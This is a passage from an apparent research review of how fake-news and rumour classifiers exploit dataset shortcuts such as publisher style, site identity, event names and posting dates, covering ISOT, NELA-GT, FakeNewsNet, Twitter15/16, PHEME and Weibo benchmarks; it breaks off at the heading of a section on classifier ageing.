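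The cause of the loss is less clear. Verma acknowledges that the subject field reflects several things at once, including topic, website section and time of collection. Cleaning also reduced the three fake subjects in the test set from 3,131 articles to about 1,310. If many of the removed articles were duplicates of articles filed under other subjects, the subject names are poor guides to topic.

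The split also leaves the strongest clue in place, since the real articles in both parts come from Reuters. The classifier might do worse on accurate reports from a newspaper it had never seen than it did on Reuters world news. Testing this would require a source-disjoint split, which is impossible with ISOT because all its real articles come from one publisher and the file does not name the publishers of the fake ones.

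### Later months

The chronological split barely lowered the score. Verma took only the period for which the corpus has both real and fake articles, sorted the articles by date, trained on the first 70 per cent and tested on the last 20 per cent. F1 was 0.977, or 0.991 after prior matching, which is no worse than on the random split. Fakes were as rare here as in the topic test, at 11.3 per cent, so rarity alone does not cause a collapse in F1.

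This is probably because the outlets stayed the same. Reuters did not change its house style between 2016 and 2017, and the flagged websites kept their photo credits and embedded videos. The period is also short, so the result is little guide to how classifiers perform over many years. A good score on a chronological split of this corpus is no evidence that a classifier has avoided the shortcut, even though researchers often recommend such splits as more realistic than random ones.

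### A stronger model and a misleading validation score

Word-count models ignore most word order, so a transformer might learn something closer to an article's meaning. Verma tested this by fine-tuning DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the same articles and splits.

| | Word-count model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, F1 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Chronological split, F1 | 0.977 | 0.992 |
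| New topics, validation F1 | 0.993 | 0.9995 |
| New topics, test F1 | 0.807 | 0.259 |
| New topics, F1 with share of fakes restored | 0.943 | 0.689 |
| New topics, ROC-AUC | 0.987 | 0.965 |

DistilBERT was better on the random and chronological splits and far worse on new topics. There it labelled most of the test set fake, which caught nearly every fake article but also misclassified about 77 per cent of the genuine Reuters world news. Its F1 was 0.26, not much above the 0.21 that flagging every article would have given. It may have learned to accept as real only articles that resembled Reuters reports about Washington, and so rejected Reuters reports from elsewhere.

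DistilBERT still ranked the articles well, as the ROC-AUC shows, but its threshold was badly wrong for the new topics. With the best possible threshold, its F1 would have been 0.80.

The usual development process would not have revealed this. Developers choose between models by their scores on a validation set, which is labelled data held back during training. Here the validation set covered the same subjects as the training set, as it must when a developer has no labelled articles on the new topics. DistilBERT scored 0.9995 on it, slightly higher than its validation score on the random split. A developer who compared the two models this way would have chosen DistilBERT, the much worse choice for new topics. When Verma repeated the experiment with five random starting points, the validation score averaged 0.9999 and the test score 0.26, with little variation in either.

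Verma concludes that the model used its extra capacity to exploit the shortcut more fully. The experiment supports this for one small transformer, trained with a standard recipe and no tuning. Larger models or other recipes might behave differently.

DistilBERT's input also kept punctuation and numbers, which the word-count models' input lacked. Verma argues that this favoured DistilBERT and so can't explain why it did worse. But punctuation also reflects house style, and a model given more style cues may rely on them more. Some of the difference in performance could therefore come from the input rather than the model's capacity.

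### From ISOT to LIAR

All of these tests use a single corpus. To see whether what the models learned carried over to another, Verma trained them on all 38,826 cleaned ISOT articles and tested them on 1,267 statements from LIAR, grouping LIAR's six verdicts into fake and real in the usual way.

The models did little better than chance, with ROC-AUC scores of 0.540 for logistic regression, 0.562 for the passive–aggressive classifier and 0.569 for DistilBERT. All three were less accurate than labelling every statement real, which would have been right 56 per cent of the time.

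However, this test changed several things at once. ISOT articles average 415 words and LIAR statements 18. A sentence from a debate has no dateline or photo credit, and it gives a word-count model few words to count. Verma checked that every LIAR statement has at least one term from the ISOT vocabulary, but one term is very little for a model that normally has 190. The meaning of the label also changed, from the reputation of a website to a verdict on a single claim.

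LIAR is also hard for any model that sees only the wording. Even classifiers trained on it reach an accuracy of only about 0.62 to 0.67, so the models trained on ISOT were likely to score low whatever they had learned. The result is good evidence that training on ISOT does not teach a model to judge political claims in general, but weak evidence about how much of the failure comes from the change of publisher.

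A second corpus of full-length articles would give a cleaner answer. Verma suggests NELA-GT, a large collection of news articles labelled by source. WELFake, another popular set of articles, would be riskier. *WELFake dataset for fake news detection in text data* describes it as a merger of four older datasets, one of which is called "Reuters", so its real articles may share ISOT's main shortcut.

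### Why the data cannot separate style from truth

Verma attributes these results to a problem of identifiability, in which the data fit two rules equally well and cannot show which is right. Under one rule, an article is fake if it lacks Reuters' style, and under the other, it is fake if what it reports is false. If every Reuters article is accurate and every article from a flagged website is false, the two rules give the same answer for every article in the corpus.

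Training works by minimising an average loss,

*L*(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*d*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

where *f*(*d*ᵢ) is the classifier's output for article *i*, *y*ᵢ is the label and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch. If two rules give the same output for every article, they have the same loss, whatever penalty the developer chooses. A validation set taken from the same corpus would not break the tie either. The algorithm will tend to settle on whichever rule is easier to learn, and recognising a newswire's style is much easier than checking facts.

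A classifier that judges style is likely to score higher on ISOT than one that judges accuracy. ISOT's compilers did not verify each article from the flagged websites, and some of the articles labelled fake are probably accurate.

| Article | ISOT label | Style rule | Truth rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, from Reuters | Real | Real | Real |
| False, from a flagged website | Fake | Fake | Fake |
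| Accurate, from a flagged website | Fake | Fake | Real |
| False, from Reuters | Real | Real | Fake |

The style rule matches the label in every row, while the truth rule matches it only in the first two. If a fifth of the articles labelled fake were accurate, a perfect fact-checker would agree with only about 90 per cent of ISOT's labels and score lower than a word-count model.

The argument applies only to what a model can learn from this corpus. A model could in principle bring outside knowledge that made it prefer the truth rule, but DistilBERT's earlier training on a large body of general text did not prevent its failure. A more direct remedy is to include true and false articles from the same publisher, so that style no longer predicts the label. Verma proposes using articles that an outlet later retracted or corrected, or pairs matched by outlet and topic.

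Xiao and Mayer made pairs of this kind to test a detector whose true training articles all came from Reuters. They made false versions of 100 articles from Reuters and 100 from *The New York Times* by changing names, negating verbs and altering statistics, which left the style and tone intact. The detector did no better than random guessing at telling the originals from the false versions.

The detector, however, correctly labelled 73 per cent of the original Reuters articles as true and 67 per cent of those from the *Times*, a difference that was not statistically significant, so it was not simply labelling Reuters articles as true. Xiao and Mayer nevertheless report that it was significantly less likely to label articles true in the Reuters set than in the *Times* set, and they conclude that house style appears to have a significant effect on how it responds to misinformation.

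## NELA-GT and FakeNewsNet: recognising websites instead of judging articles

A classifier trained on ISOT can score well by recognising Reuters. Even in a collection with hundreds of outlets, a classifier can learn the outlets one by one if every article takes its label from its publisher. NELA-GT, a series of yearly news collections, has this weakness. FakeNewsNet, another popular benchmark, has verdicts on individual stories, but the way its compilers found them created other shortcuts.

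### How the compilers collected the articles

Nørregaard, Horne and Adali (2019) describe the first release in *NELA-GT-2018*. From February to November 2018, they checked the RSS feeds (machine-readable lists of new articles) of 194 outlets twice a day and collected 713,534 articles. They gathered ratings of the outlets from eight organisations, including Media Bias/Fact Check and NewsGuard. Forty outlets had no rating from any of the eight.

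They give three reasons for labelling outlets besides saving work. Fact-checkers concentrate on stories that attract attention, news can mislead without stating anything false, and a publisher label is available as soon as a known outlet publishes an article.

The 2019 release, *NELA-GT-2019* (Gruppi, Horne and Adalı, 2020), reduced the ratings to three labels. It labels an outlet unreliable if Media Bias/Fact Check lists it as a conspiracy or pseudoscience site, or rates its factual reporting low or very low. Outlets rated mixed are labelled mixed, and those rated high or very high are labelled reliable. Every article gets its outlet's label. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) cites a *Daily Mail* report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The researchers judged the report reliable and very similar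 to that day's coverage on highly rated sites such as the BBC, but it is labelled unreliable in the data because the *Mail* has a low rating.

For *FakeNewsNet*, Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018) took 432 fake and 624 real political stories from the fact-checker PolitiFact, and 5,323 fake celebrity stories that the fact-checking website GossipCop had scored below 5 out of 10. Almost 90 per cent of GossipCop's scores were that low, so they needed another source of real celebrity stories. They report using the website E! Online and treating everything on it as real, which would tie the label to the publisher much as in ISOT.

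The released data look more mixed than that. In *A Heuristic-driven Uncertainty based Ensemble Framework for Fake News Detection*, Das, Basak and Dutta (2021) counted 2,244 websites in their copy and 1,769 articles from people.com, 89 per cent of them labelled "real".

GossipCop did not link to the stories it checked, so Shu and colleagues searched for them on Google. GossipCop's headlines often state the correction, as in "Jennifer Aniston NOT Wearing Brad Pitts Engagement Ring", so a program first removed the negative words. Such a search can return the wrong article. Zhou and colleagues suspect this happened with an article about celebrities' reactions to a terror attack in New York, which is labelled "fake" even though it backs up each reaction with a tweet.

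### What a simple model finds

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a new dataset with a word-count model before trying stronger models. On FakeNewsNet, logistic regression reached about 78 per cent accuracy from the headlines alone, while a BERT model given both the headline and the article reached 81 per cent. The words that counted most towards "fake" included "trump", "brad", "pitt" and "jenner", while those for "real" included "season", "awards", "at" and "the". Gossip fact-checkers pick sensational stories about famous people, so the model had learned to recognise the kind of story GossipCop checks.

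About three-quarters of FakeNewsNet's articles are real. If the test set had the same mix, a model that labelled every article "real" would have scored about 75 per cent, which would mean neither model learned much.

They ran the same check on Fakeddit, about a million Reddit posts whose labels depend on where each post appeared. Logistic regression scored 86.9 per cent, slightly above the 86.4 that Fakeddit's compilers had reported for BERT. Its strongest predictors included "psbattle", a tag from a photo-editing contest, and "colorized". Words like these, together with the small gap between a simple model and a strong one, are a good reason to suspect that the dataset is biased. The gap alone doesn't prove it, since the text may just contain little evidence for either model to use.

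### Ten sites and a perfect memory

Suppose ten sites publish 100 articles each, and five of the sites are reliable. A model has learned only to identify an article's site from its style and give the article the label that site had in training. It labels articles "real" if they come from sites that were not in its training data. The developer sets aside 200 articles for testing.

| Test articles | Correct | Accuracy |
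|---|---|---|
| Random, 20 from each of the ten sites | 200 | 100% |
| All from two new sites, one reliable and one unreliable | 100 | 50% |
| All from two new sites, both reliable | 200 | 100% |
| All from two new sites, both unreliable | 0 | 0% |

There are 45 ways to choose the two new sites. Twenty-five give one of each kind, ten give two reliable sites and ten give two unreliable ones, so the average accuracy is 50 per cent. When there are few sites, the accuracy on a single source-disjoint split can be far from this average, so researchers need to repeat the test with different sites held out.

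### The fall on unfamiliar sites

Zhou and colleagues ran this comparison on NELA-GT-2018, using the labels from the 2019 release and equal numbers of reliable and unreliable articles. They did not run it on FakeNewsNet or Fakeddit. They tested logistic regression and RoBERTa, and averaged the source-disjoint results over five splits of the sites.

They also shuffled the labels among the sites and then trained the models on a random split. Each site's articles still shared one label, but that label was no longer related to the site's reliability.

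| Model and input | Random split | Random split, shuffled labels | No shared sites (standard deviation) | Fall when no site is shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, headline | 77.5% | 66.3% | 67.2% (4.1) | 10.3 points |
| RoBERTa, headline | 85.2% | 74.4% | 70.4% (4.3) | 14.8 points |
| RoBERTa, headline and article | 96.9% | 95.0% | 80.4% (11.9) | 16.6 points |

With shuffled labels, a model can succeed only by recognising sites, and RoBERTa still scored 95 per cent when it had the full article. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models bypass the real task and memorise each site's label. The experiment shows that memorising is enough for a near-perfect score on a random split, but a model trained on the true labels may also learn something else. The 80 per cent score on unfamiliar sites, where guessing would give 50, suggests that some of what it learns applies to new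 sites.

RoBERTa's performance on new sites varied widely, from under 60 per cent on the worst of the five divisions to over 90 per cent on the best. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the model does well on a new site that resembles a training site with the same label. They measured how far apart the sites were in RoBERTa's internal representation, and found that the ten sites with the highest accuracy were relatively closer to a site with the same label than the ten with the lowest. This evidence is partly circular, because the classifier uses the same representation to make its decision, so articles it classifies correctly will tend to lie near others with the same label. The explanation is still plausible, and if it is right, the classifier is likely to do poorly on new sites that don't resemble the old ones.

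Zhou and colleagues also labelled each site by a vote among the model's predictions for its articles. RoBERTa then classified 88 per cent of the unfamiliar sites correctly from headlines and 85 per cent from headlines and articles, but always choosing the more common label would have been right for 69 per cent. Accuracy was lower for sites with fewer than 100 articles, which would include a newly launched site. The model's correct answers were often about sport and its errors about politics, where mistakes matter more. Accuracy showed no clear decline over time when the researchers tested the models on articles from each month of 2019, so changing the site lowered accuracy far more than changing the date. Verhoeven and colleagues later tested classifiers on unseen publishers in a much larger collection.

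### Rankings that depend on the test

Zhou and colleagues used two standard text models. *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification* (Bozarth and Budak, 2020) used five classifiers that other researchers had published, including two that depend on how people share the news.

They used two datasets, both with publisher labels from Media Bias/Fact Check. Election-2016 has 231,600 articles from 1,390 sites, which they found through tweets about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. The other has 304,100 articles from the 130 NELA-GT-2018 sites that had a usable rating. They deleted the names of outlets from the text, then tested each classifier on a random split, on later articles, and on sites missing from the training data.

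RDEL, a neural network that uses common words and phrases, had an AUC of 0.97 on the random split of NELA-GT and 0.72 on new sites. Deleting the outlets' names evidently left other clues to the source in the text. Bozarth and Budak point out, for example, that *The New York Times* customarily refers to the president as "Mr." NELA, a classifier that uses measures of style, sentiment and readability instead of particular words, fell less on Election-2016, from 0.80 to 0.73. The two classifiers that use sharing data also had similar scores across the tests.

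Scores also depended on the dataset. BTC, which combines style measures with numerical representations of words, scored 0.96 on a random split of NELA-GT but 0.78 on a random split of Election-2016. Nearly all the election articles cover the same two candidates, so a classifier can rely less on differences in topic.

The ranking of classifiers even depended on the metric. On new sites in Election-2016, a classifier called CSI, which tracks tweets about an article and the users who share it, came second by AUC and fourth by F1. It had the highest precision of the five classifiers and the lowest recall. High precision would suit a company deciding which sites to ban from its advertising service, since a false accusation costs an honest publisher money. A researcher compiling a list of suspicious sites for people to check would want high recall instead.

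### Which outlets suffer the errors

Bozarth and Budak then examined which kinds of credible outlet each classifier wrongly flagged as fake, using new sites in Election-2016. The last column lists the kinds whose articles each classifier flagged significantly more often than those of other credible outlets.

| Classifier | Main input | Credible outlets it flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| RDEL | Words and phrases | Conservative, small |
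| BTC | Style and word representations | Conservative, small, recent |
| NELA | Style, sentiment, readability | Small; conservative on weaker evidence |
| CSI | Tweets and the users who share articles | Conservative, small |
| HOAX | Which users share which articles | Conservative, recent |

HOAX had the best F1, though a poor one at 0.42, and NELA had 0.39. Choosing by F1 alone would favour HOAX, even though its errors depended far more on a source's political leaning. HOAX flagged articles from credible conservative outlets 40 percentage points more often than those from credible liberal ones, compared with a gap of 10 points for NELA. It also passed articles from liberal fake-news sites as real 57 points more often than those from conservative ones, while NELA showed no gap.

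The training data contain few liberal fake-news sites, which may explain the political gap. Bozarth and Budak also cite an argument that some established right-leaning outlets repeated false claims from fake-news sites. If so, some of the flagged articles were false even though their outlets were labelled credible. Publisher labels cannot show which articles were false, which also makes the topic results hard to interpret. Four of the five classifiers were more likely to classify a fake-news site's articles as credible if they were about the election, but those articles may have been accurate.

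Gruppi, Horne and Adali (2022), in *NELA-GT-2022*, a later release with 361 outlets, urge researchers to use evaluations like Bozarth and Budak's.

### Using reputation openly

An outlet's reputation can still be good evidence. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found that experts generally agree on which outlets are better. It combined the ratings into a list of 11,520 domains. *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (Luehring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) found that NewsGuard's ratings rarely change.

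Developers can also improve a classifier by deliberately adding information about a source's reputation. Das and colleagues calculated how often each website and author in FakeNewsNet's training data had the label "fake", and combined these rates with the output of several text models. This raised the F1 score from 0.877 to 0.916. A rule that overrode the text models only when more than 94 per cent of a website's training articles had the same label raised the score, but following every website's majority label lowered it to 0.853. Many gossip sites publish both true and false stories, so a site's majority label can be wrong for a particular article. Das and colleagues attribute some of the remaining errors to authors and websites that are rare in the data, so unfamiliar sites remain a problem.

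Zhou and colleagues observe that anyone who wants to block known unreliable sites can keep a list of them. A classifier is needed only for sites with few or no labelled articles. If a text classifier has learned to recognise the known sites without its developer noticing, it identifies them less reliably than the list would.

| Case | List of rated domains | Text classifier that has memorised outlets |
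|---|---|---|
| Known outlet | Gives the rating openly | Usually gives the same answer, but presents it as a judgement of the article |
| Unknown outlet | Gives no rating, so an editor can step in | Gives a label anyway, based on which known outlets the text resembles |
| Outlet whose standards change | An editor changes one entry | Keeps the old label if the style stays the same, until someone retrains it |
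| Blocked site that moves to a new address | Misses it until someone rates the new address | May recognise the style |
| Imitation of a real outlet | Distinguishes the two addresses | May accept the copied style |

In the fourth case, the classifier has a real advantage. Bozarth and Budak report that over 30 per cent of the fake-news sites active in 2016 had since closed, and that owners of blocked sites were creating new ones for the 2020 election. But *Predicting Factuality of Reporting and Bias of News Media Sources* (2018) mentions ABCnews.com.co, a fake version of ABCnews.com. A list can catch this site by its address, however well it copies the original.

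A list of rated sources is useful only if it is kept up to date and covers enough sources. According to *Updates to Ratings*, NewsGuard reviews its ratings regularly and adds a note to the page when one changes. The company states elsewhere that it covers more than 35,000 sources and that these account for over 95 per cent of online engagement with news. Lists cover a much smaller share of everything people post. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, matching links against two lists of domains labelled only about 2.2 per cent of the records from X.

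The choice of list and cut-off also matters. Bozarth, Saraf and Budak (2020), in *Higher Ground?*, found that estimates of how much fake news circulated in 2016 varied significantly with the list, although trends over time were moderately consistent. Luehring and colleagues warn that reducing NewsGuard's 100-point scale to "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" can distort trends, and recommend keeping the full scale. A developer can keep it when using an explicit list, but a text classifier trained on the two-way labels has already lost the finer distinctions.

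## Twitter and Weibo rumours: later posts, and signals that arrive too late

A news article is complete when it is published, but a social media post collects replies and reposts for weeks. Rumour classifiers often use these reactions as well as the post itself. The reactions provide more evidence, but many of those in a benchmark arrived long after a live system would have had to decide.

### Four datasets and what models take from them

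In this research, a rumour is a claim that nobody has confirmed when it starts to circulate, so it may turn out to be true. Most studies use the same four datasets. Weibo is a Chinese platform similar to Twitter.

| Dataset | Source posts | Labels | Origin of the posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 1,490 | True, false, unverified, non-rumour | Tweets matching stories on fact-checking sites, and tweets from news accounts |
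| Twitter16 | 818 | The same four | The same kinds of source |
| PHEME | 5,802 (five events) or 6,425 (nine) | Rumour or non-rumour; rumours are also true, false or unverified | Tweets about breaking news |
| Weibo | 4,664 | False rumour or non-rumour | Rumours debunked by Weibo's own service, and posts from mainstream media |

A model can use the text of the source post, the author's profile (such as the number of followers), attached images, the replies, and the tree that shows who replied to or reposted whom. Bian, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Rumor Detection on Social Media with Bi-Directional Graph Convolutional Networks*, built a well-known model of the tree, Bi-GCN. The source post is the root, and a link joins each reply or repost to the post it responds to. Each post starts as a list of word weights, which the network updates in two steps of the form

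*H*ₖ = σ(*Â* *H*ₖ₋₁ *W*ₖ₋₁)

Each row of *H* describes one post, *Â* records the links between posts, *W* holds the learned weights and σ sets negative numbers to zero. Each step mixes a post's numbers with those of its neighbours. One half of the network passes information down from the root to the replies, and the other half passes it back up. The model then averages over all the posts and gives a probability for each label.

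Bi-GCN reached 88.6 per cent accuracy on Twitter15, 88.0 on Twitter16 and 96.1 on Weibo, all on random splits. Xia and Jia (2026) still use these benchmarks in *RumorGuard*, and report 88.3, 88.2 and 95.6 per cent for a newer model that learns which replies matter most.

### The same event on both sides of a random split

Twitter15 and Twitter16 contain tweets found by keyword search for events that fact-checkers had ruled on, and each tweet is labelled with the verdict on its event. Wu and Hooi (2022) examine the effects of this method in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*. The largest event in Twitter15 is the death of the actor Paul Walker. All 80 tweets about it are labelled "true", and 78 of them contain his name. A random split puts some of these tweets in the training set and others in the test set, where the name alone reveals the label.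 Events with more than five such tweets supply over 70 per cent of each dataset.

Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023), in *It's about Time*, list 20 papers that used random splits of the four datasets, then measure how much such splits inflate the scores. They reduced each dataset to two classes, sorted the posts in each class by date, trained on the earliest 70 per cent and tested on the latest 20 per cent. The table gives F1 averaged over the two classes.

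| Dataset | Logistic regression, random split | Logistic regression, later posts | BERT, random split | BERT, later posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 85.0 | 41.4 | 87.9 | 52.8 |
| Twitter16 | 89.3 | 48.7 | 91.5 | 47.2 |
| PHEME | 80.9 | 63.5 | 84.8 | 75.7 |
| Weibo | 90.1 | 77.9 | 91.2 | 87.5 |

On Twitter15 and Twitter16, both models fell to about the level of guessing. Mu and colleagues suggest that scores fell less on the other two datasets because those are larger. The way tweets were labelled may also matter. PHEME's annotators judged each tweet separately, so the name of an event reveals less about a tweet's label.

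The Weibo result may still be too high. The rumours and non-rumours in Weibo and Twitter16 come from periods that do not overlap, so Mu and colleagues had to sort each class separately. The later rumours in the test set therefore still come from the rumour period, and a model can benefit from recognising that period. For Twitter15 and PHEME, they could also run a strict chronological split, and BERT's scores were similar (52.9 and 73.7).

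The overlap between training and test sets includes near-copies, which are test posts that differ from a training post by only a few characters. On Twitter15, 35 of the 149 posts in a random test set were near-copies, compared with 3 of 148 in the chronological one. BERT classified all 35 correctly.

But near-copies explain little of the fall in accuracy. Without them, BERT's accuracy on the random test set would have been 89.5 per cent instead of 91.9, still far above the 57.4 per cent it reached on later posts. On Twitter16, it would have been 93.0 per cent instead of 94.0, compared with 58.5 on later posts. Most of the overlap is probably between posts that describe the same event in different words.

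Wu and Hooi tested this more directly by keeping all posts about an event on the same side of the split. They ran eight models on balanced four-label datasets, where random guessing would score 25 per cent. The best accuracy fell from 89.2 to 42.8 per cent on Twitter15, from 90.2 to 44.3 on Twitter16 and from 69.2 to 43.4 on PHEME.

Recognising that people are passing on an unconfirmed claim seems to carry over to new events much better than judging whether the claim is true. In *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection* (2021), RoBERTa sorted PHEME's rumours into true, false and unverified with an F1 of 87.7 on a random split, but only 29.0 when tested on the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, an event it had not trained on. When Mu and colleagues held out one event at a time and used BERT to classify only whether a tweet was a rumour, it still scored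 70.7.

### Dates and trees as shortcuts

The date alone can reveal many of the labels. A tweet's ID encodes its posting time, and *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines* found that a model given only the first three digits had an F1 of 80.1 on Twitter15's four labels. In a later check with two labels, Thibault and colleagues got 85.6 on Twitter15 and 95.9 on Twitter16. A developer would not deliberately use these digits as input, but words in the news carry some of the same information. In Twitter15, for example, "Trump" and "Clinton" appear only in unverified and non-rumour tweets.

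The tree also contains a shortcut, because the compilers merged several older collections to balance the labels. One of these supplied only true rumours, which spread fast and drew relatively few reactions. Wu and Hooi trained a simple model using only the number of reactions and the time they spanned. Even when the training and test data shared no events, it scored 55.6 per cent on Twitter16, higher than any of the eight full models. On PHEME, which comes from a single collection, it scored 26.9 per cent, about the same as guessing.

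Wu and Hooi's remedy adds information from the publisher's other posts, which raised the best accuracy on new events to about 62 per cent on Twitter15, 65 on Twitter16 and 46 on PHEME. However, they show that for most publishers in Twitter15, all posts have the same label. Their training and test sets cover different events but can share publishers, so part of the gain may come from recognising accounts, much as article classifiers recognise websites.

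### Whether replies and profiles help with later rumours

Reactions might make a model less dependent on the topic, because people can doubt any rumour in similar words. Mu, Song and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*. They used forward (chronological) splits, which train on older posts and test on newer ones, and backward splits, which do the reverse. They also used Weibo 20, a newer set of 6,068 Weibo posts. Some of the accuracies are below.

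| Dataset | Model's input | Random | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | Post (BERT) | 61.5% | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Twitter15 | Post and profile | 73.9% | 41.3% | 35.3% |
| Twitter15 | Post and reply tree (Bi-GCN) | 83.8% | 41.5% | 49.8% |
| Weibo 20 | Post (BERT) | 92.0% | 73.8% | 89.8% |
| Weibo 20 | Post and replies | 95.9% | 85.0% | 94.0% |
| Weibo 20 | Replies only | 92.5% | 85.1% | 94.4% |

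Mu and colleagues state that Bi-GCN's accuracy on Twitter15 drops by at least 39.4 per cent. This must be a relative drop, since the smaller of the two drops is 34.0 percentage points. That drop is 40.6 per cent of the random-split score, which doesn't quite match. The corresponding figure for Twitter16 is 39.46 per cent, so the 39.4 figure may come from that dataset.

The forward result is the relevant one for live use, because nobody can train on next year's rumours. On Weibo 20, BERT lost 18 points going forward but only 2 going backward. Mu and colleagues suggest this is because rumours recur. The score from a single chronological split therefore depends heavily on which period the developer tests.

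On Weibo 20, a classifier given only the replies did as well as one given both the post and the replies. Mu and colleagues found that replies to false rumours often contain words such as "false", "really?" and "truth". Users had already started to debunk these rumours, so the model can rely on someone else's verdict, as it can with PolitiFact's explanations in LIAR. Such a model could help a platform find rumours that its users have already challenged, but not ones that nobody has questioned yet.

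Replies don't always help classifiers. In Wu and Hooi's tests on new events, a simple network's accuracy on Twitter15 rose from 33.8 per cent with the post alone to 48.7 per cent with the replies added, but on PHEME it fell from 42.8 to 32.6 per cent.

On the original Weibo dataset, a model given only the author's profile scored 88.7 per cent on a random split and 93.6 per cent on the forward split. All the non-rumours in that dataset come from mainstream media, so the model may simply have learned to recognise news organisations' accounts. On Twitter15, a profile-only model scored 38.3 per cent on a random split.

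Images, like words, can link a test post to its event. Mu and colleagues found that tweets about the same event, such as a plane crash, often carry similar pictures. They tested an image-only model on Sun-MM, a set of 2,374 tweets, and its accuracy fell from 72.6 per cent on the random split to 65.5 per cent on the forward split. Always choosing the larger class would be right for about 71 per cent of the full set.

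Some newer studies use harder tests. *Rumor Detection by Multi-task Suffix Learning based on Time-series Dual Sentiments* (2025) tests its model on later posts, on unseen events, and on Reddit after training on Twitter.

### Moving between datasets

Ni, Li and Kao (2021), in *True or False*, trained BERT on each of five datasets and tested each model on all five. They used only the text of the post or headline, because a rumour has no replies when it first appears. GossipCop and PolitiFact are the two parts of FakeNewsNet. The figures are F1 scores.

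| Trained on | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | PHEME | GossipCop | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 89.6 | 60.6 | 38.5 | 50.3 | 43.4 |
| Twitter16 | 47.7 | 91.1 | 40.5 | 24.2 | 28.9 |
| PHEME | 45.7 | 25.8 | 84.3 | 50.9 | 56.3 |
| GossipCop | 43.4 | 47.1 | 44.3 | 81.6 | 57.9 |
| PolitiFact | 37.3 | 32.7 | 47.5 | 37.5 | 86.4 |

Fifteen of the 20 transfers score below 50, and Ni and colleagues describe the results as worse than random prediction. A model can score below 50 without having learned the opposite of the truth. If the scores average F1 over both classes, a model that gives every item the same label scores only 33 on a balanced test set. The model trained on Twitter16 leans heavily towards the label "false". On a separate test of 200 common-sense statements, half of them false, it correctly labelled 98 of the 100 false ones but was right on only 49 per cent of the whole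 set. It labelled both "Human blood is generally blue" and "Human blood is generally red" as false.

The PHEME results also measure rumour detection rather than truth detection. Ni and colleagues count 3,830 PHEME tweets as true and 1,972 as false, but these are the numbers of non-rumours and rumours. Some of those rumours later proved true, so a model that judged truth perfectly would still be marked wrong on them.

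Ni and colleagues found more direct evidence of shortcuts by searching for clue words. The models trained on Twitter15 and Twitter16 both associated "Obama" with "false". The Twitter15 model also associated "Paul" with "true", as the Twitter16 model did "Sydney". When Ni and colleagues reversed the meaning of the sentences containing these words and changed the labels to match, accuracy fell from 89.7 to 73.1 per cent on Twitter15 and from 91.1 to 68.6 per cent on Twitter16.

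### How accuracy depends on the wait

Even a model that handled new events well would need its inputs in time. In the data that Bian and colleagues used, the reactions to a post span an average of 56 days in Twitter15, 35 days in Twitter16 and 103 days in Weibo. A score based on the full tree of reactions therefore measures how well a model classifies a post weeks after it appeared.

Early-detection tests exclude everything that arrived after a set deadline. Xiong, Yang and Kang (2018), in *A Gradient Tree Boosting based Approach to Rumor Detecting on Sina Weibo*, separate features that are fixed at posting, such as message length, from those that change, such as the number of comments, and recalculate the changing ones for each deadline. They compared their model with GRU-2, an earlier neural network that models how the discussion develops.

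| Hours after posting | GRU-2 | Xiong and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1% | 89.1% |
| 4 | 83.6% | 90.7% |
| 8 | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| 12 | 88.1% | 91.1% |
| 24 | 91.2% | 93.1% |

GRU-2 gained 14 points by waiting a day, during which the rumour could keep spreading. The newer model gained only 4, because it started from a much higher score. It also uses the author's profile, which is available from the start. But if the non-rumours in this dataset also come from media accounts, part of the newer model's early accuracy may again come from recognising news organisations.

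Some early-detection papers measure the delay in posts instead of hours. *Rumor Detection on Twitter with Claim-Guided Hierarchical Graph Attention Networks* (2021) reports that its model needs only about 30 posts on the two Twitter datasets, or about four hours on PHEME, to reach its full accuracy. Thirty responses may arrive within minutes of a celebrity's tweet but may never arrive for a small account. Mu and colleagues also list this paper among those that used random splits, so its model may have learned the event in training and needed few replies to recognise it.

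Wu and Hooi tested their model on new events with only part of the discussion available. Given the earliest 10 per cent of comments, it scored 57.5 per cent on Twitter15, 60.7 on Twitter16 and 46.3 on PHEME. These figures are more realistic than those from random splits, but a live system could not apply this cut-off because the total number of comments a post will receive is not known in advance.

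Xia and Jia found that all the models they tested were relatively weak with the source post alone and improved as comments arrived. On Twitter16, however, several got slightly worse after 12 hours, probably because later comments added noise. Xia and Jia had to leave the PolitiFact data out of this test because its posts have no timestamps.

### Who can obtain the reactions

A platform has its own replies, reposts and profiles as soon as they exist. Outsiders have found this data harder to get since 2023, when Twitter, now called X, ended free access to its data interface, including the free programme for academics, and began charging for most uses. An outside company that wants to run a tree-based classifier on X must pay for a continuous supply of replies or get X's cooperation.

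The European Union's Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to provide it. This access is for research into risks to society in the EU, so a commercial filter could not use it. Xia and Jia note that profile data are also often incomplete or unavailable for privacy reasons. Their 2026 experiments used archived datasets whose replies were already years old.

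## Whether classifiers age: later news and AI-written articles

BERT fell to about the level of guessing on later posts from Twitter15, but word-count models' scores barely dropped when they were tested on later months of ISOT. To explain the difference, we need to know what changes over time and how much each classifier depends on it. Horne, Nørregaard and Adali (2019) tracked classifiers' decline week by week in *Robust Fake News Detection Over Time and Attack*.

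### Forty weeks of political news

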